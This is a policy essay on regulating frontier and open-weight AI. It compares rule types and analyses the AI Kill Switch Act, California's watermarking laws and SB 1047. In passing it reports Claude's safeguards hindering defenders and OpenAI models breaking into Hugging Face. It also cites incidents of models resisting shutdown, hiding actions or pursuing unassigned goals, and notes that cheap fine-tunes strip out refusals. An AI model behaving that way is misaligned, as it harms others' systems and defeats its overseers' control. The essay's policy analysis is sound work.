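Testing mandates have no category of their own in this scheme. A rule that requires developers to run a test and report the result is a simple management rule, because it makes managers look at a problem they might have ignored. A rule that requires the model to pass the test is closer to an outcome standard, with the test score standing in for the outcome. A call for "mandatory testing" of AI models can mean either. A developer whose model does badly could comply with the first kind of rule by reporting the result, but would violate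 the second.

### When each kind works

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of rule depends mainly on how cheaply the government can measure results and how much companies differ from one another and change from year to year.

| | Similar companies, stable technology | Varied companies or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | Design mandate or outcome standard | Outcome standard |
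| Results costly to measure | Design mandate | Safety protocol |

American meat inspection moved towards the bottom right of this table in the 1990s. Inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is little use for detecting bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry companies to identify the hazards at every stage of processing and the points where they could control each one, set a limit for each point, and keep records showing that they stayed within it. The companies chose the limits and the equipment. They did not need approval for their plans, but inspectors could read the plans and records and later find a plan inadequate.

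Chemical safety followed a similar course after an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. A 1992 American rule applied to facilities as different as drug factories and public wastewater plants, so no single piece of equipment would have suited them all. The rule required each facility to analyse what could go wrong in its processes, write operating procedures, certify them every year and audit its compliance every three years.

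Advanced AI seems to belong in the same category. The harms that worry legislators most are rare and very large, so regulators can't wait for them to happen and count them, and the tests used instead give conflicting results. The technology also changes within months. Variety between companies is a weaker reason to put AI in this category, since only a small number of developers work at the frontier and they train their models in broadly similar ways.

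But regulators choose protocols in that case partly because the alternatives are worse. Coglianese and Lazer called it perhaps the most challenging situation for a regulator, and their argument assumes that the government can at least say what a good plan contains. A meat company knows that heat kills bacteria and can write its limit as a temperature. Nobody has an equivalent limit for a model that might help with a cyberattack, and experts dispute both what to measure and how much is too much. Legislatures know too little to write a sensible design mandate, and for the same reason inspectors will find it hard to recognise a bad protocol.

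### One danger, four rules

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from helping with serious cyberattacks. The table gives one possible rule of each kind and shows how it would apply to both ways of releasing a model.

| Kind of rule | What the law orders | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design mandate | Run a filter that blocks requests for working exploits | The developer can apply it to every user, and an inspector can check that it is on | The developer can supply a filter, but people running private copies can leave it off |
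| Testing mandate | Let a government body test the model on simulated networks before release, and publish the result | Testers can repeat the work after each update | Testers have to finish before the weights are public, and should also try a copy with its refusals trained away |
| Outcome standard | Do not release a model that materially helps cause an attack doing over $100 million of damage | The developer can watch for misuse and cut it short | The developer answers for what strangers do with copies it cannot see |
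| Safety protocol | Write, publish and follow a plan for assessing this danger and keeping it low | The plan can rely on filters, monitoring and account bans | The plan has to rely on testing, on delay and on a decision about whether to publish |

The filter is the easiest of the four to enforce on a hosted model, but it would do little to stop a determined attacker who has downloaded the model. It could also hinder defenders, as Claude's safeguards did during Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026. A law requiring such filters everywhere would force developers to repeat that mistake until the legislature amended it.

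Testing suits open-weight models better, because all the work happens while the developer still controls the model. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that a short deadline is workable, at least for a preliminary assessment. Choosing the test is difficult. How GLM-5.3 compared with the American models depended on the hacking test used, so a statute that named a single test could have given a misleading impression of it. It would be safer for the statute to name the testing body and let it choose the test.

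The outcome standard is the most direct rule, but probably the least practical for open-weight models. After an attack, investigators may never learn which model the attacker used, because the developer has no logs from a privately run copy. Even if they do, the developer can argue that another free model would have worked as well. The threat of a very large penalty might still make developers more careful, but they may expect never to face it, and some could not pay it.

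Only the safety protocol requirement can be worded the same way for open-weight and closed models and still be sensible for both. A good protocol for an open-weight model would include steps like Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3. However, a developer could also meet the requirement with a page of good intentions.

### The kill switch bill

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a design mandate for the most powerful models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 90 days to write rules requiring certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down altogether. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities.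 Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

This design mandate is loose because it specifies what the switch must do and leaves the engineering to the company. Developers of hosted models can already do most of what it requires. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The bill's larger change is to give the government the power to order companies to use the switch.

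The bill mostly avoids requiring developers of open-weight models to do things they cannot do. It covers only companies that run a model or a system containing it, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Training the model must also have used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. A developer that only publishes weights would therefore not have to build a switch that could not work. A cloud company that took in enough money from hosting another developer's open-weight model would need a switch for its own servers.

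The bill is harder to apply to a company that both hosts a model and releases its weights. If Moonshot met the revenue test, it could switch off Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own service, but a strict reading of the duty to "shut down such technology" might seem to include downloaded copies too. The agency could avoid this result when it updates the definitions each year, because the bill requires it to consider how a model's weights are made available. Rep. Ted Lieu seems to have had hosted models in mind. In his office's statement, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he justified the urgency by citing unauthorised hacking by "advanced closed-weight models".

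The bill may not have covered the best-known case of such hacking, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The bill was introduced days after the news of the break-in, although its text is dated 13 July. It applies to models that a company makes available to others, and one of the two models was unreleased. Its definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which is how OpenAI described the exercise that went wrong. The government could reply that a model is no longer being tested once it is inside another company's systems, but the bill should make that explicit.

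Most of the incidents on the bill's list involve models that resist shutdown, hide what they are doing or pursue goals nobody gave them. Deliberate use of an obedient model for an attack is a different problem, and a shutdown switch controlled by the developer would not stop an attacker who runs a private copy. The bill had not passed when Lieu spoke on 6 August. SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

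### Watermarks and licences

California's AI Transparency Act is a design mandate already in force. The state enacted it in 2024 as SB 942 and amended it in 2025 through AB 853. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 30 September SB 1000 changed much of it, effective immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

The Act's main requirement is a hidden, machine-readable label in every image, video or sound recording that an AI system creates or substantially alters. The label must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time, and it must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". The Act does not cover text, so it does not address malicious code written by a model. A design mandate is reasonable for pictures from a hosted service, because industry standards for such labels exist and an inspector can generate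 a picture and check for the label.

Anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight image model can delete the code that adds the label. A developer could instead train the model to put a mark in the image itself, but a user might remove that behaviour with further training. SB 1000 may have eased this problem. The earlier text, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act*, required labels that were hard to remove "to the extent it is technically feasible". The new text, published by CalMatters (2026), moves the feasibility condition to the front, so that it applies to the whole duty to label. The natural reading is that a developer must release its model with the best labelling it can manage. A harsher reading is that nobody may publish an image model whose labels users can strip out, but that would in effect ban open-weight image models, and the legislature never announced such a ban.

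The earlier Act also tried to use licences to control what happened after release. Developers had to require by contract that anyone licensing their systems keep the labelling intact. According to National Law Review, a developer that knew a licensee had removed the labelling had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in objecting that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design. People build on such software because the original developer cannot later withdraw permission, and the Act would have required developers to keep the power to do so.

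SB 1000 replaced this with a procedure that a developer can follow without revoking anything:

1. The developer tells licensees about their duties when it grants the licence.
2. If it learns that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules, it has 72 hours to end that licensee's permission or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report which it did.
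4. If the licensee does neither or does not reply, the developer reports it to California's Attorney General.

The developer has no duty to monitor or investigate licensees. The legal duty to stop now rests on the person who altered the system, and the state enforces it, which is an improvement. That duty is still hard to enforce against an anonymous downloader, as the word "identifiable" suggests. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Gavin Newsom also signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks the same day. That ban likewise targets whoever deletes them.

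SB 1000 made the Act much broader in another respect. The Act had applied to producers of systems with more than a million monthly users, and now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. That could include a hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned image model. A small provider can meet its duty to offer a free tool for checking labels by pointing users to somebody else's tool, but it still has to put the labels in. When the Act took effect, the penalty was $5,000 per violation per day, so a single violation left uncorrected for a year could cost about $1.8 million.

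From 1 January 2027, AB 853 places a duty on any website that offers a generative AI system's source code or weights for download to Californians. According to CalMatters' summary, such a site may not knowingly make available a system that fails to place the required labels. Hugging Face plainly fits the description. Because a site controls what it lists, this is a more promising place for a duty than the original developer's dealings with people it doesn't know. Much will depend on how "knowingly" is interpreted, since a site that examines its models carefully may learn things it has to act on, which a site that checks nothing would mostly avoid. Unless regulators give some credit for checking, the rule could discourage it.

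### Age checks and free software

A California law unrelated to AI safety ran into the same problem. The Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, enacted in 2025, requires companies that provide operating systems to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this easily. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) explains that it is not easy for Linux, a family of free operating systems, because small groups of volunteers maintain some of them and some have no central user accounts. The Act also seemed to make people responsible for an age check if they had only contributed code that ended up in an operating system.

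Legislators responded with AB 1856. The version Slater described in September 2026 limits the duty to complete consumer products and exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or app under terms that let people "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

This exemption works for age checks because the exempt software is a small part of what children use, and a child who installs Linux to avoid an age prompt poses little threat to others. An equivalent exemption in a law about cyberattacks would be a mistake. Many open-weight licences let people copy, redistribute and modify a model, so the exemption could release some of the most capable open models from every duty, including tests their developers are able to run. The models attackers most want would also be the least regulated. Slater argued that open projects should not be exempt as such, but that each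 party's duties should match what it knows and controls.

### Duties that follow control

The fullest statement of that principle is *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on dri.es by Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web-publishing system Drupal. He divides the duties for an open-weight model among four parties. The developer is responsible for training, testing and the decision to release. The site that distributes the weights is responsible for showing where they came from and checking the files. A company that builds a product on the model is responsible for what data and tools the product can reach, and which of its actions need a person's approval. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer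 who then causes harm.

By this principle, the kill switch bill is mostly well targeted. The original licence-revocation rule was badly targeted, and SB 1000 corrected much of that error. The principle also explains what was wrong with AB 1043 without implying that free software should be exempt from regulation.

Tying duties to control has a weakness, because developers choose how much control to keep. If duties depended only on the control a developer has now, a company could shed most of them by publishing its weights, and the law would encourage the act that makes misuse hardest to stop. The law should instead consider the control a developer had when it decided to publish. Buytaert accepts something close to this. He treats release decisions as the developer's responsibility and agrees that publication may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control.

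The principle is also incomplete for private copies. Someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital controls the copy and is fully responsible for its use, but that responsibility does not protect the hospital. In Buytaert's scheme, a product builder can limit permissions and keep logs, but an attacker who builds his own tools will do neither. For the worst misuse, several of the scheme's layers are therefore missing, and the law depends heavily on what the developer did before release. This is a reason to ask more of developers at that stage, but not to make them liable for every later use.

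### Plans on paper

The main objection to safety protocols is that companies write their own rules. They can promise little, or promise a lot and quietly fail to do it. Coglianese and Lazer modelled this problem as two decisions by a company. The company first decides whether to plan, by comparing the cost of planning with what it expects to gain from the results and with the penalty for not planning. Once it knows what the plan would cost to carry out, it decides whether to do so or risk a second penalty.

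Sometimes requiring companies to plan is enough. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to follow the plans. About 80% of facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably because wasting chemicals costs money. AI developers have some similar incentives, since a hacked or embarrassing product is bad for business. But a developer that holds back a finished model because criminals might use it to attack others loses revenue, and the benefit goes mostly to strangers. Coglianese and Lazer thought that cases like this, in which companies have too little reason to plan or to follow through, were probably the most common, and that the government then has to enforce both steps.

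Enforcing only the second step can backfire. In one of their examples, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, so planning is worth up to $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover something the regulator forces it to fix at a cost of $2 million, the expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000, and the company prefers not to plan. An AI developer could likewise avoid testing for a dangerous ability because a bad result would force it to act. This is a strong argument for combining a protocol with a testing mandate, so that the developer cannot skip the tests.

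A calculation with invented figures shows why fines for breaking a protocol are not enough either. Suppose a vague protocol that requires nothing costs $2 million to write, while a strict one costs $40 million to write and follow. A developer could also write the strict one for $2 million and ignore it. Let A be the expected penalty for having an inadequate protocol and B the expected penalty for breaking one's own protocol. Each expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

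| The developer's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Vague protocol | $2 million + A |
| Strict protocol, followed | $40 million |
| Strict protocol, ignored | $2 million + B |

The developer follows a strict protocol only if the expected fine for adopting a vague protocol and the expected fine for breaching a strict one are both above $38 million. If the chance of having to pay is one in five, each actual fine would have to exceed $190 million. If the law punishes breaches but not vague protocols, the developer always does better with a vague protocol, however high the fine for a breach. A bigger fine for a breach even makes it riskier to promise anything definite. These figures leave out reputation, lawsuits and conscience, which all push developers towards doing more, but a law should not depend on them.

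The remedy for weak promises is a minimum standard of care. It might require a developer to take reasonable care in both writing and following the protocol, or it might list what every protocol must contain. American environmental rules for chemical plants list the required contents in some detail, including separate instructions for startup, normal running, emergency shutdown and other conditions. Massachusetts asks only for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer observed that inspectors can't tell a good plan from a bad one when requirements are vague, but that very detailed requirements take away the flexibility that was the reason for choosing protocols. For AI, a short list would probably be enough to start with. It could require open-weight developers to state how they tested the model after fine-tuning and what result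 would have stopped the release.

Publication also puts pressure on developers by letting customers, journalists and rivals compare their promises. Massachusetts gave up this pressure by keeping its companies' plans confidential. Publication shows only what a developer has promised, so outsiders need some access to its records to know whether it kept its word.

Audits can supply that if the auditors understand what they are examining. In 2002 Congress's audit office found that the Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant under its authority, but they typically lacked the expertise to judge the new safety plans. Good AI auditors may be harder to find. California began building a system for them in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on third-party audits and independent assessments, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party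 audits* (2026). One, SB 813, sets up a framework for outside bodies to assess the safety risks of AI systems.

The timing of an audit matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If an audit finds that a company has neglected its monitoring of a hosted model, the company can fix the problem, and users are safer from then on. But when a developer publishes weights without running a test it had promised, a later audit can't remove the copies already in circulation. The state can fine the developer, which may make the next release safer. To protect people from the current release, someone has to check the protocol, and whether the developer has followed it, before the weights are published.

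Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, and five individuals wrote to US Senate leaders on 16 September 2026. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked that any federal law let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. As evidence, they cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts.

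The incidents show that existing laws have gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53, California's law requiring published protocols, did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. That is evidence that the law was too narrow, but not necessarily that companies should never write protocols. The letter also doesn't specify what form the government's standards would take. An agency could prescribe safeguards, tests, limits on what a model may do, or the contents of a protocol, but it would face the same problems of measurement and changing technology with any of them.

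In meat inspection, the Department of Agriculture let companies write their own plans but set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which it could measure. It could not rely on the limits alone, because laboratories test only a few samples and some meat has to leave the plant before the results come back. An AI regulator could use a similar mixture, setting limits for the few dangerous abilities that have reasonably good tests and leaving the rest to protocols.

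It would need clear legislative authority to do so. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had exceeded its powers with the *Salmonella* limit, because the test partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model could similarly object that a dangerous ability was already present in the weights it received.

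## What SB 1047 required of developers

SB 1047 would have addressed the fine-tuner's objection with a size threshold. Under the bill, a company that did enough further training on a downloaded model became its developer and took on all of a developer's duties. Below the threshold, the fine-tuner had no duties, and the original developer had to plan for what might happen. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), and the Senate passed it the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

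### Which models counted

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". A model was covered only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Salaries and data did not count toward the $100 million. No existing model was that large when the bill was before the Assembly. A June 2024 bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put the most advanced models then at roughly a tenth of the compute threshold.

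Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change both operation counts, but only the Legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

A model was covered only if it met both tests, so the harder test to meet determined coverage. If 10¹⁸ operations cost $1, then 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, and the two tests for a new model coincide. But $10 million of fine-tuning buys only 10²⁵ operations at that price, a third of the number required. The price has to fall to about 33 cents before $10 million buys enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, expected computing to be that cheap by 2027. After that, the dollar amounts would determine coverage, and the agency could exempt more models by raising the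 operation counts but could not cover more by lowering them.

An earlier version of the bill also covered models that used less computing power but could be expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶-operation model of 2024. On 5 June 2024 the California Legislature replaced that performance test with the cost test. This gave developers more certainty, because they know a model's budget before training but not its benchmark scores. However, a developer that reached the same ability cheaply, for example by distilling a rival's model, would have had no duties.

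### Copies and fine-tuned versions

The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for exact copies of a model, copies changed without fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10²⁵ operations. Some duties covered only derivatives "controlled by the developer", which excluded downloaded copies. Other duties also covered downloaded copies, even unmodified ones, and these duties mattered most to a developer deciding whether to publish weights.

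The test for whether a modified model counted as a derivative or a new model changed several times in 2024. At first, any modified copy was a derivative, however much training had gone into it. The 5 June text set a threshold of a quarter of the computing power used to train the original model, and the Assembly committee replaced that with a fixed threshold of 3×10²⁵ operations. The two rules give similar results for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. For one trained with 10²⁷, the fixed threshold is 3% of the original computing power, so responsibility would pass to the fine-tuner after much less additional training.

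The committee still doubted that a developer could guarantee a model would stay safe after others had retrained it that much. It cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure. The committee kept the threshold and gave regulators the power to adjust it.

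In August Wiener added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model was not a developer and had no obligations, and no agency could alter the figure. Only a fine-tuner's own spending counted toward the threshold, because fine-tuners might not know how much fine-tuning a model had already had before its release.

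This amendment seems to contain a drafting error. The final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10²⁵ operations and its cost "exceeds ten million dollars". Under a literal reading, a $500 fine-tune that removes a model's refusals is neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The committee's June text had no dollar figure in its definition of either term. By 22 August, the bill used the same phrase in both definitions, so somebody probably copied it from one to the other.

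The bill's supporters read it differently. Their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version, and thezvi likewise treated cheap fine-tunes as the original developer's responsibility. A court would probably have agreed, since the bill was to be construed liberally in line with its purposes. The literal reading would not have helped a careless developer much anyway, because the developer's safety protocol had to address fine-tuning regardless of its cost, and harm still counted if the original model had materially enabled it.

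### What counted as critical harm

Most of the duties aimed to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave "precise instructions" for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
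- other harms of comparable severity to public safety and security.

A model that helped criminals steal $50 million from a bank would not have met the definition.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a narrow version of the marginal risk test. An earlier draft counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The committee objected that the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree could escape the bill because a person could have used a knife, so it limited the exception to information. In August, Wiener added the words about an ordinary person so that a developer could not excuse a model that pieced together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers.

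The information also had to be available from sources "other than a covered model", so a developer could not defend its release by saying that a rival's covered model gave the same answers. This would have partly prevented developers from counting on one another to publish.

But another exclusion might have allowed the same defence after all. Harm counted only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled it. In their summary, the bill's supporters expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the damage anyway. A developer could argue that a rival's free model would have served just as well, and the bill doesn't specify whether a court should accept that argument.

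### Duties before training

SB 1047 required developers to put "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before they began training a covered model. This was an outcome standard, qualified by the word "reasonable". The protections had to suit the risk, including the risk from well-resourced hackers, but the bill did not name specific measures.

The protections had to prevent unauthorised access, misuse and "unsafe post-training modifications". The bill defined a post-training modification as any change to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning it, giving it tools, removing its safeguards or building it into other software. It did not define "unsafe". On its own, a duty to prevent unsafe modifications seems incompatible with publishing weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

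The cybersecurity duty covered only the model and derivatives "controlled by the developer", and a downloaded copy is a derivative the developer does not control. The clause seems to have been aimed at leaks and theft, since the 5 June version listed "inadvertent release" of the weights among the things to prevent. Someone could still argue that publishing the weights is itself a failure to protect the model, but the bill dealt with deliberate publication in its rules on release.

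The developer also had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant halting any training run and switching off every version of the model, original or derivative, that was "controlled by a developer". This was a loose design mandate, like the later kill switch bill.

A company that had published its weights would have needed a way to stop the model on its own servers, but not copies on other people's machines, and it would not have had to put a hidden switch in the weights. Before shutting down the model, it would also have had to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power company that relied on the model.

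Earlier drafts were less clear. Those from before June defined a shutdown as covering all copies in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", but did not specify which person. The 5 June text narrowed this to the original developer and operators of large computing clusters, and added a complicated exception for certain licences. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was hard to interpret. The committee then limited the derivatives covered to those the developer controls, and the final text applied the same limit to the model itself. The committee said open-source users could be confident that their downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

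The bill required operators of very large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer using enough capacity to train a covered model. Operators also had to be able to shut down whatever that customer was training or running, which could include a private copy of a model. A qualifying cluster could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, enough in theory to reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. The rule would not have applied to a person running a downloaded model on a few rented chips, who would have used far too little capacity.

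### The safety protocol

The largest duty before training was to write a safety protocol and follow it. The bill did not choose the developer's safeguards or tests, but it did list what the protocol had to contain:

- protections that would amount to reasonable care if the developer carried them out successfully;
- requirements specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them;
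- a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- an account of how the tests dealt with post-training modifications, and with the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous one;
- the conditions for a full shutdown;
- the procedure for changing the protocol.

The list partly addresses the complaint that companies can satisfy such laws with a short statement of good intentions. thezvi joked that a document in which Meta promised only to laugh at safety would have met the bill's bare definition of a protocol, so long as Meta was bound to follow it, but such a document would not have met the list's requirements. A developer planning an open release also could not have relied only on tests of the unmodified model, because the protocol had to explain how it assessed modified versions.

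The developer had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol "as written". It also had to publish the protocol, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and give the state's Attorney General the full version on request.

Earlier versions of the bill let a developer avoid much of this by certifying before training that its model would have no dangerous capabilities and claiming a "limited duty exemption". The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer would have to train the model to find out whether it was allowed to train it. The committee abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would need a protocol. In August, Wiener dropped the requirement to specify tests before training and instead required developers to record the tests they actually used before release.

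### Duties before use or release

A second set of duties applied before a developer released a covered model or used it internally. Training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance did not count as use, so the developer could run the model to test it.

The developer first had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. This was a milder kind of testing mandate, because the bill did not name a test, a testing body or a passing score. The developer had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

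The developer then had to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm from the model and its derivatives. This standard of conduct did not require a particular design. It covered derivatives outside the developer's control, so a developer of open-weight models had to consider whether its safeguards would still work once other people could modify the model. But because the duty was to take reasonable care, the developer would not automatically violate it if somebody removed the safeguards.

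The next duty was to take reasonable care that the actions of a model and its derivatives could be "accurately and reliably attributed to them", as far as reasonably possible. The bill again set an outcome and left the method open. A company with a hosted model could keep logs, but one that published weights might have had to rely on watermarks, which users can try to remove. How much the duty required of open-weight developers would have depended heavily on how "reasonably possible" was interpreted.

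Finally, the developer could not use or release a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. This was the bill's firmest rule and the one that mattered most for open weights. It depended on the level of risk, so it could apply before anyone had been hurt. Even a developer with a well-written protocol could not have released a model if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

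An earlier draft required developers to "refrain" from releasing such models. The committee worried that this only meant trying not to release them, so it made the prohibition explicit. Neither version specified how much risk is unreasonable. The supporters' summary defined it as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives developers little guidance. The same model could also pass this test as a hosted service but fail it as a download, because filters and monitoring reduce the risk from a hosted model.

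### Duties after release

The remaining duties were meant to keep the protocol up to date and to show whether the developer was following it. They did not prescribe a design, a test or a result.

| Duty | What the developer had to do | Effect once the weights were public |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | Re-examine the protocol, the safeguards and the model's capabilities | Could improve the next release, but not copies people already had |
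| Audit | From 2026, hire an outside auditor every year and publish the report with redactions | Could expose a broken promise, but not reverse the release |
| Compliance statement | Have the chief technology officer or someone more senior sign one within 30 days of first use or release, then yearly | Had to assess what harm derivatives might enable |
| Incident report | Tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Covered derivatives the developer controlled, so probably not misuse of a stranger's copy |
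| Whistleblower protection | Let staff report violations or unreasonable risks to the state, and provide an anonymous internal channel | Also protected warnings about models too small for the bill to cover |

Under the committee's June text, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final bill would have required annual audits from 2026 but no certificate before release, so an audit could have come too late to stop a developer from releasing a model's weights.

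The incident rule was broader than the one in the 2026 kill switch bill. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it had no exception for structured testing. If OpenAI's models were large enough to be covered, the company would probably have had to report the models' break-in at Hugging Face. It could have argued, however, that the break-in did not raise the risk of a harm as large as the bill required.

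### Enforcement and the August amendments

Earlier versions of the bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' certifications and advise the Attorney General on violations, but Wiener removed it in August after complaints about overhead. The existing Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds, issued safety guidance and written binding rules for auditors. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with a seat for someone from the open-source community, would have had to approve all of these.

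Developers had to consider the agency's guidance but did not have to follow it. The bill did not require a regulator's approval before release. Without the division, no specialist office would have been responsible for reading developers' filings, leaving that work to the Attorney General, auditors and any members of the public who read the published versions.

The standard of care also changed. Before June, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. The 5 June text required "reasonable assurance" instead, and the August amendments changed this to "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. The first two standards required the developer to reach a conclusion about the model, while reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. This suits open-weight models better, because a developer can show that it tested for fine-tuning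 but cannot give assurances about what strangers will do with the model.

To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts were to consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. A protocol can fail because it requires too little or because the developer doesn't follow it, and the factors covered both problems.

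Only the Attorney General could sue under these provisions. The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximums were $20 million and $60 million. In the earlier illustration with invented figures, following a strict protocol saved a developer money only if the fine exceeded $190 million. The first-violation penalty could exceed that amount only if the training compute cost more than $1.9 billion.

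Under the August version, the state could collect these penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Courts could also award damages, including punitive damages, which might be much larger than the penalties. For a violation that had not yet hurt anybody, the main remedy was a court order to stop or correct it. Calvin called the requirements for such an order high but reachable. The June version was nearly the reverse, allowing fines before any harm but court orders only after harm or an imminent risk.

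The August changes also removed perjury charges for false certifications. The final bill voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to users in exchange for access to its products. A company that published dangerous weights could not have used the licence to make downloaders responsible for the company's own violations.

*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reported that Wiener pointed to the $10 million threshold and the words "controlled by the developer" as responses to open-source concerns. Those changes protected most fine-tuners and removed a shutdown duty that developers could not have met, but the original developer still had to consider cheap modifications by others before releasing a model.

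### Who owes what after a fine-tune

Suppose company A trains a model with 2×10²⁶ operations for $200 million and publishes the weights. Company B downloads a copy and fine-tunes it, paying the same price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. The table shows who has a developer's duties for B's version.

| B spends | Operations | Status of B's version | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2×10²¹ | Derivative, on the supporters' reading | A |
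| $20 million | 2×10²⁵ | Derivative | A |
| $40 million | 4×10²⁵ | New covered model | B |

In the $2,000 case, most of A's work comes before release. A has to explain in its protocol how its tests account for fine-tuning, so it would be wise to try a cheap fine-tune itself. If the altered model gives precise instructions for attacking a power grid, A has to decide whether the risk of publishing the weights is unreasonable. After release, A doesn't have to find B, monitor B's copy or be able to switch it off. B has no duties under the bill, although criminal law and ordinary negligence law still apply to it.

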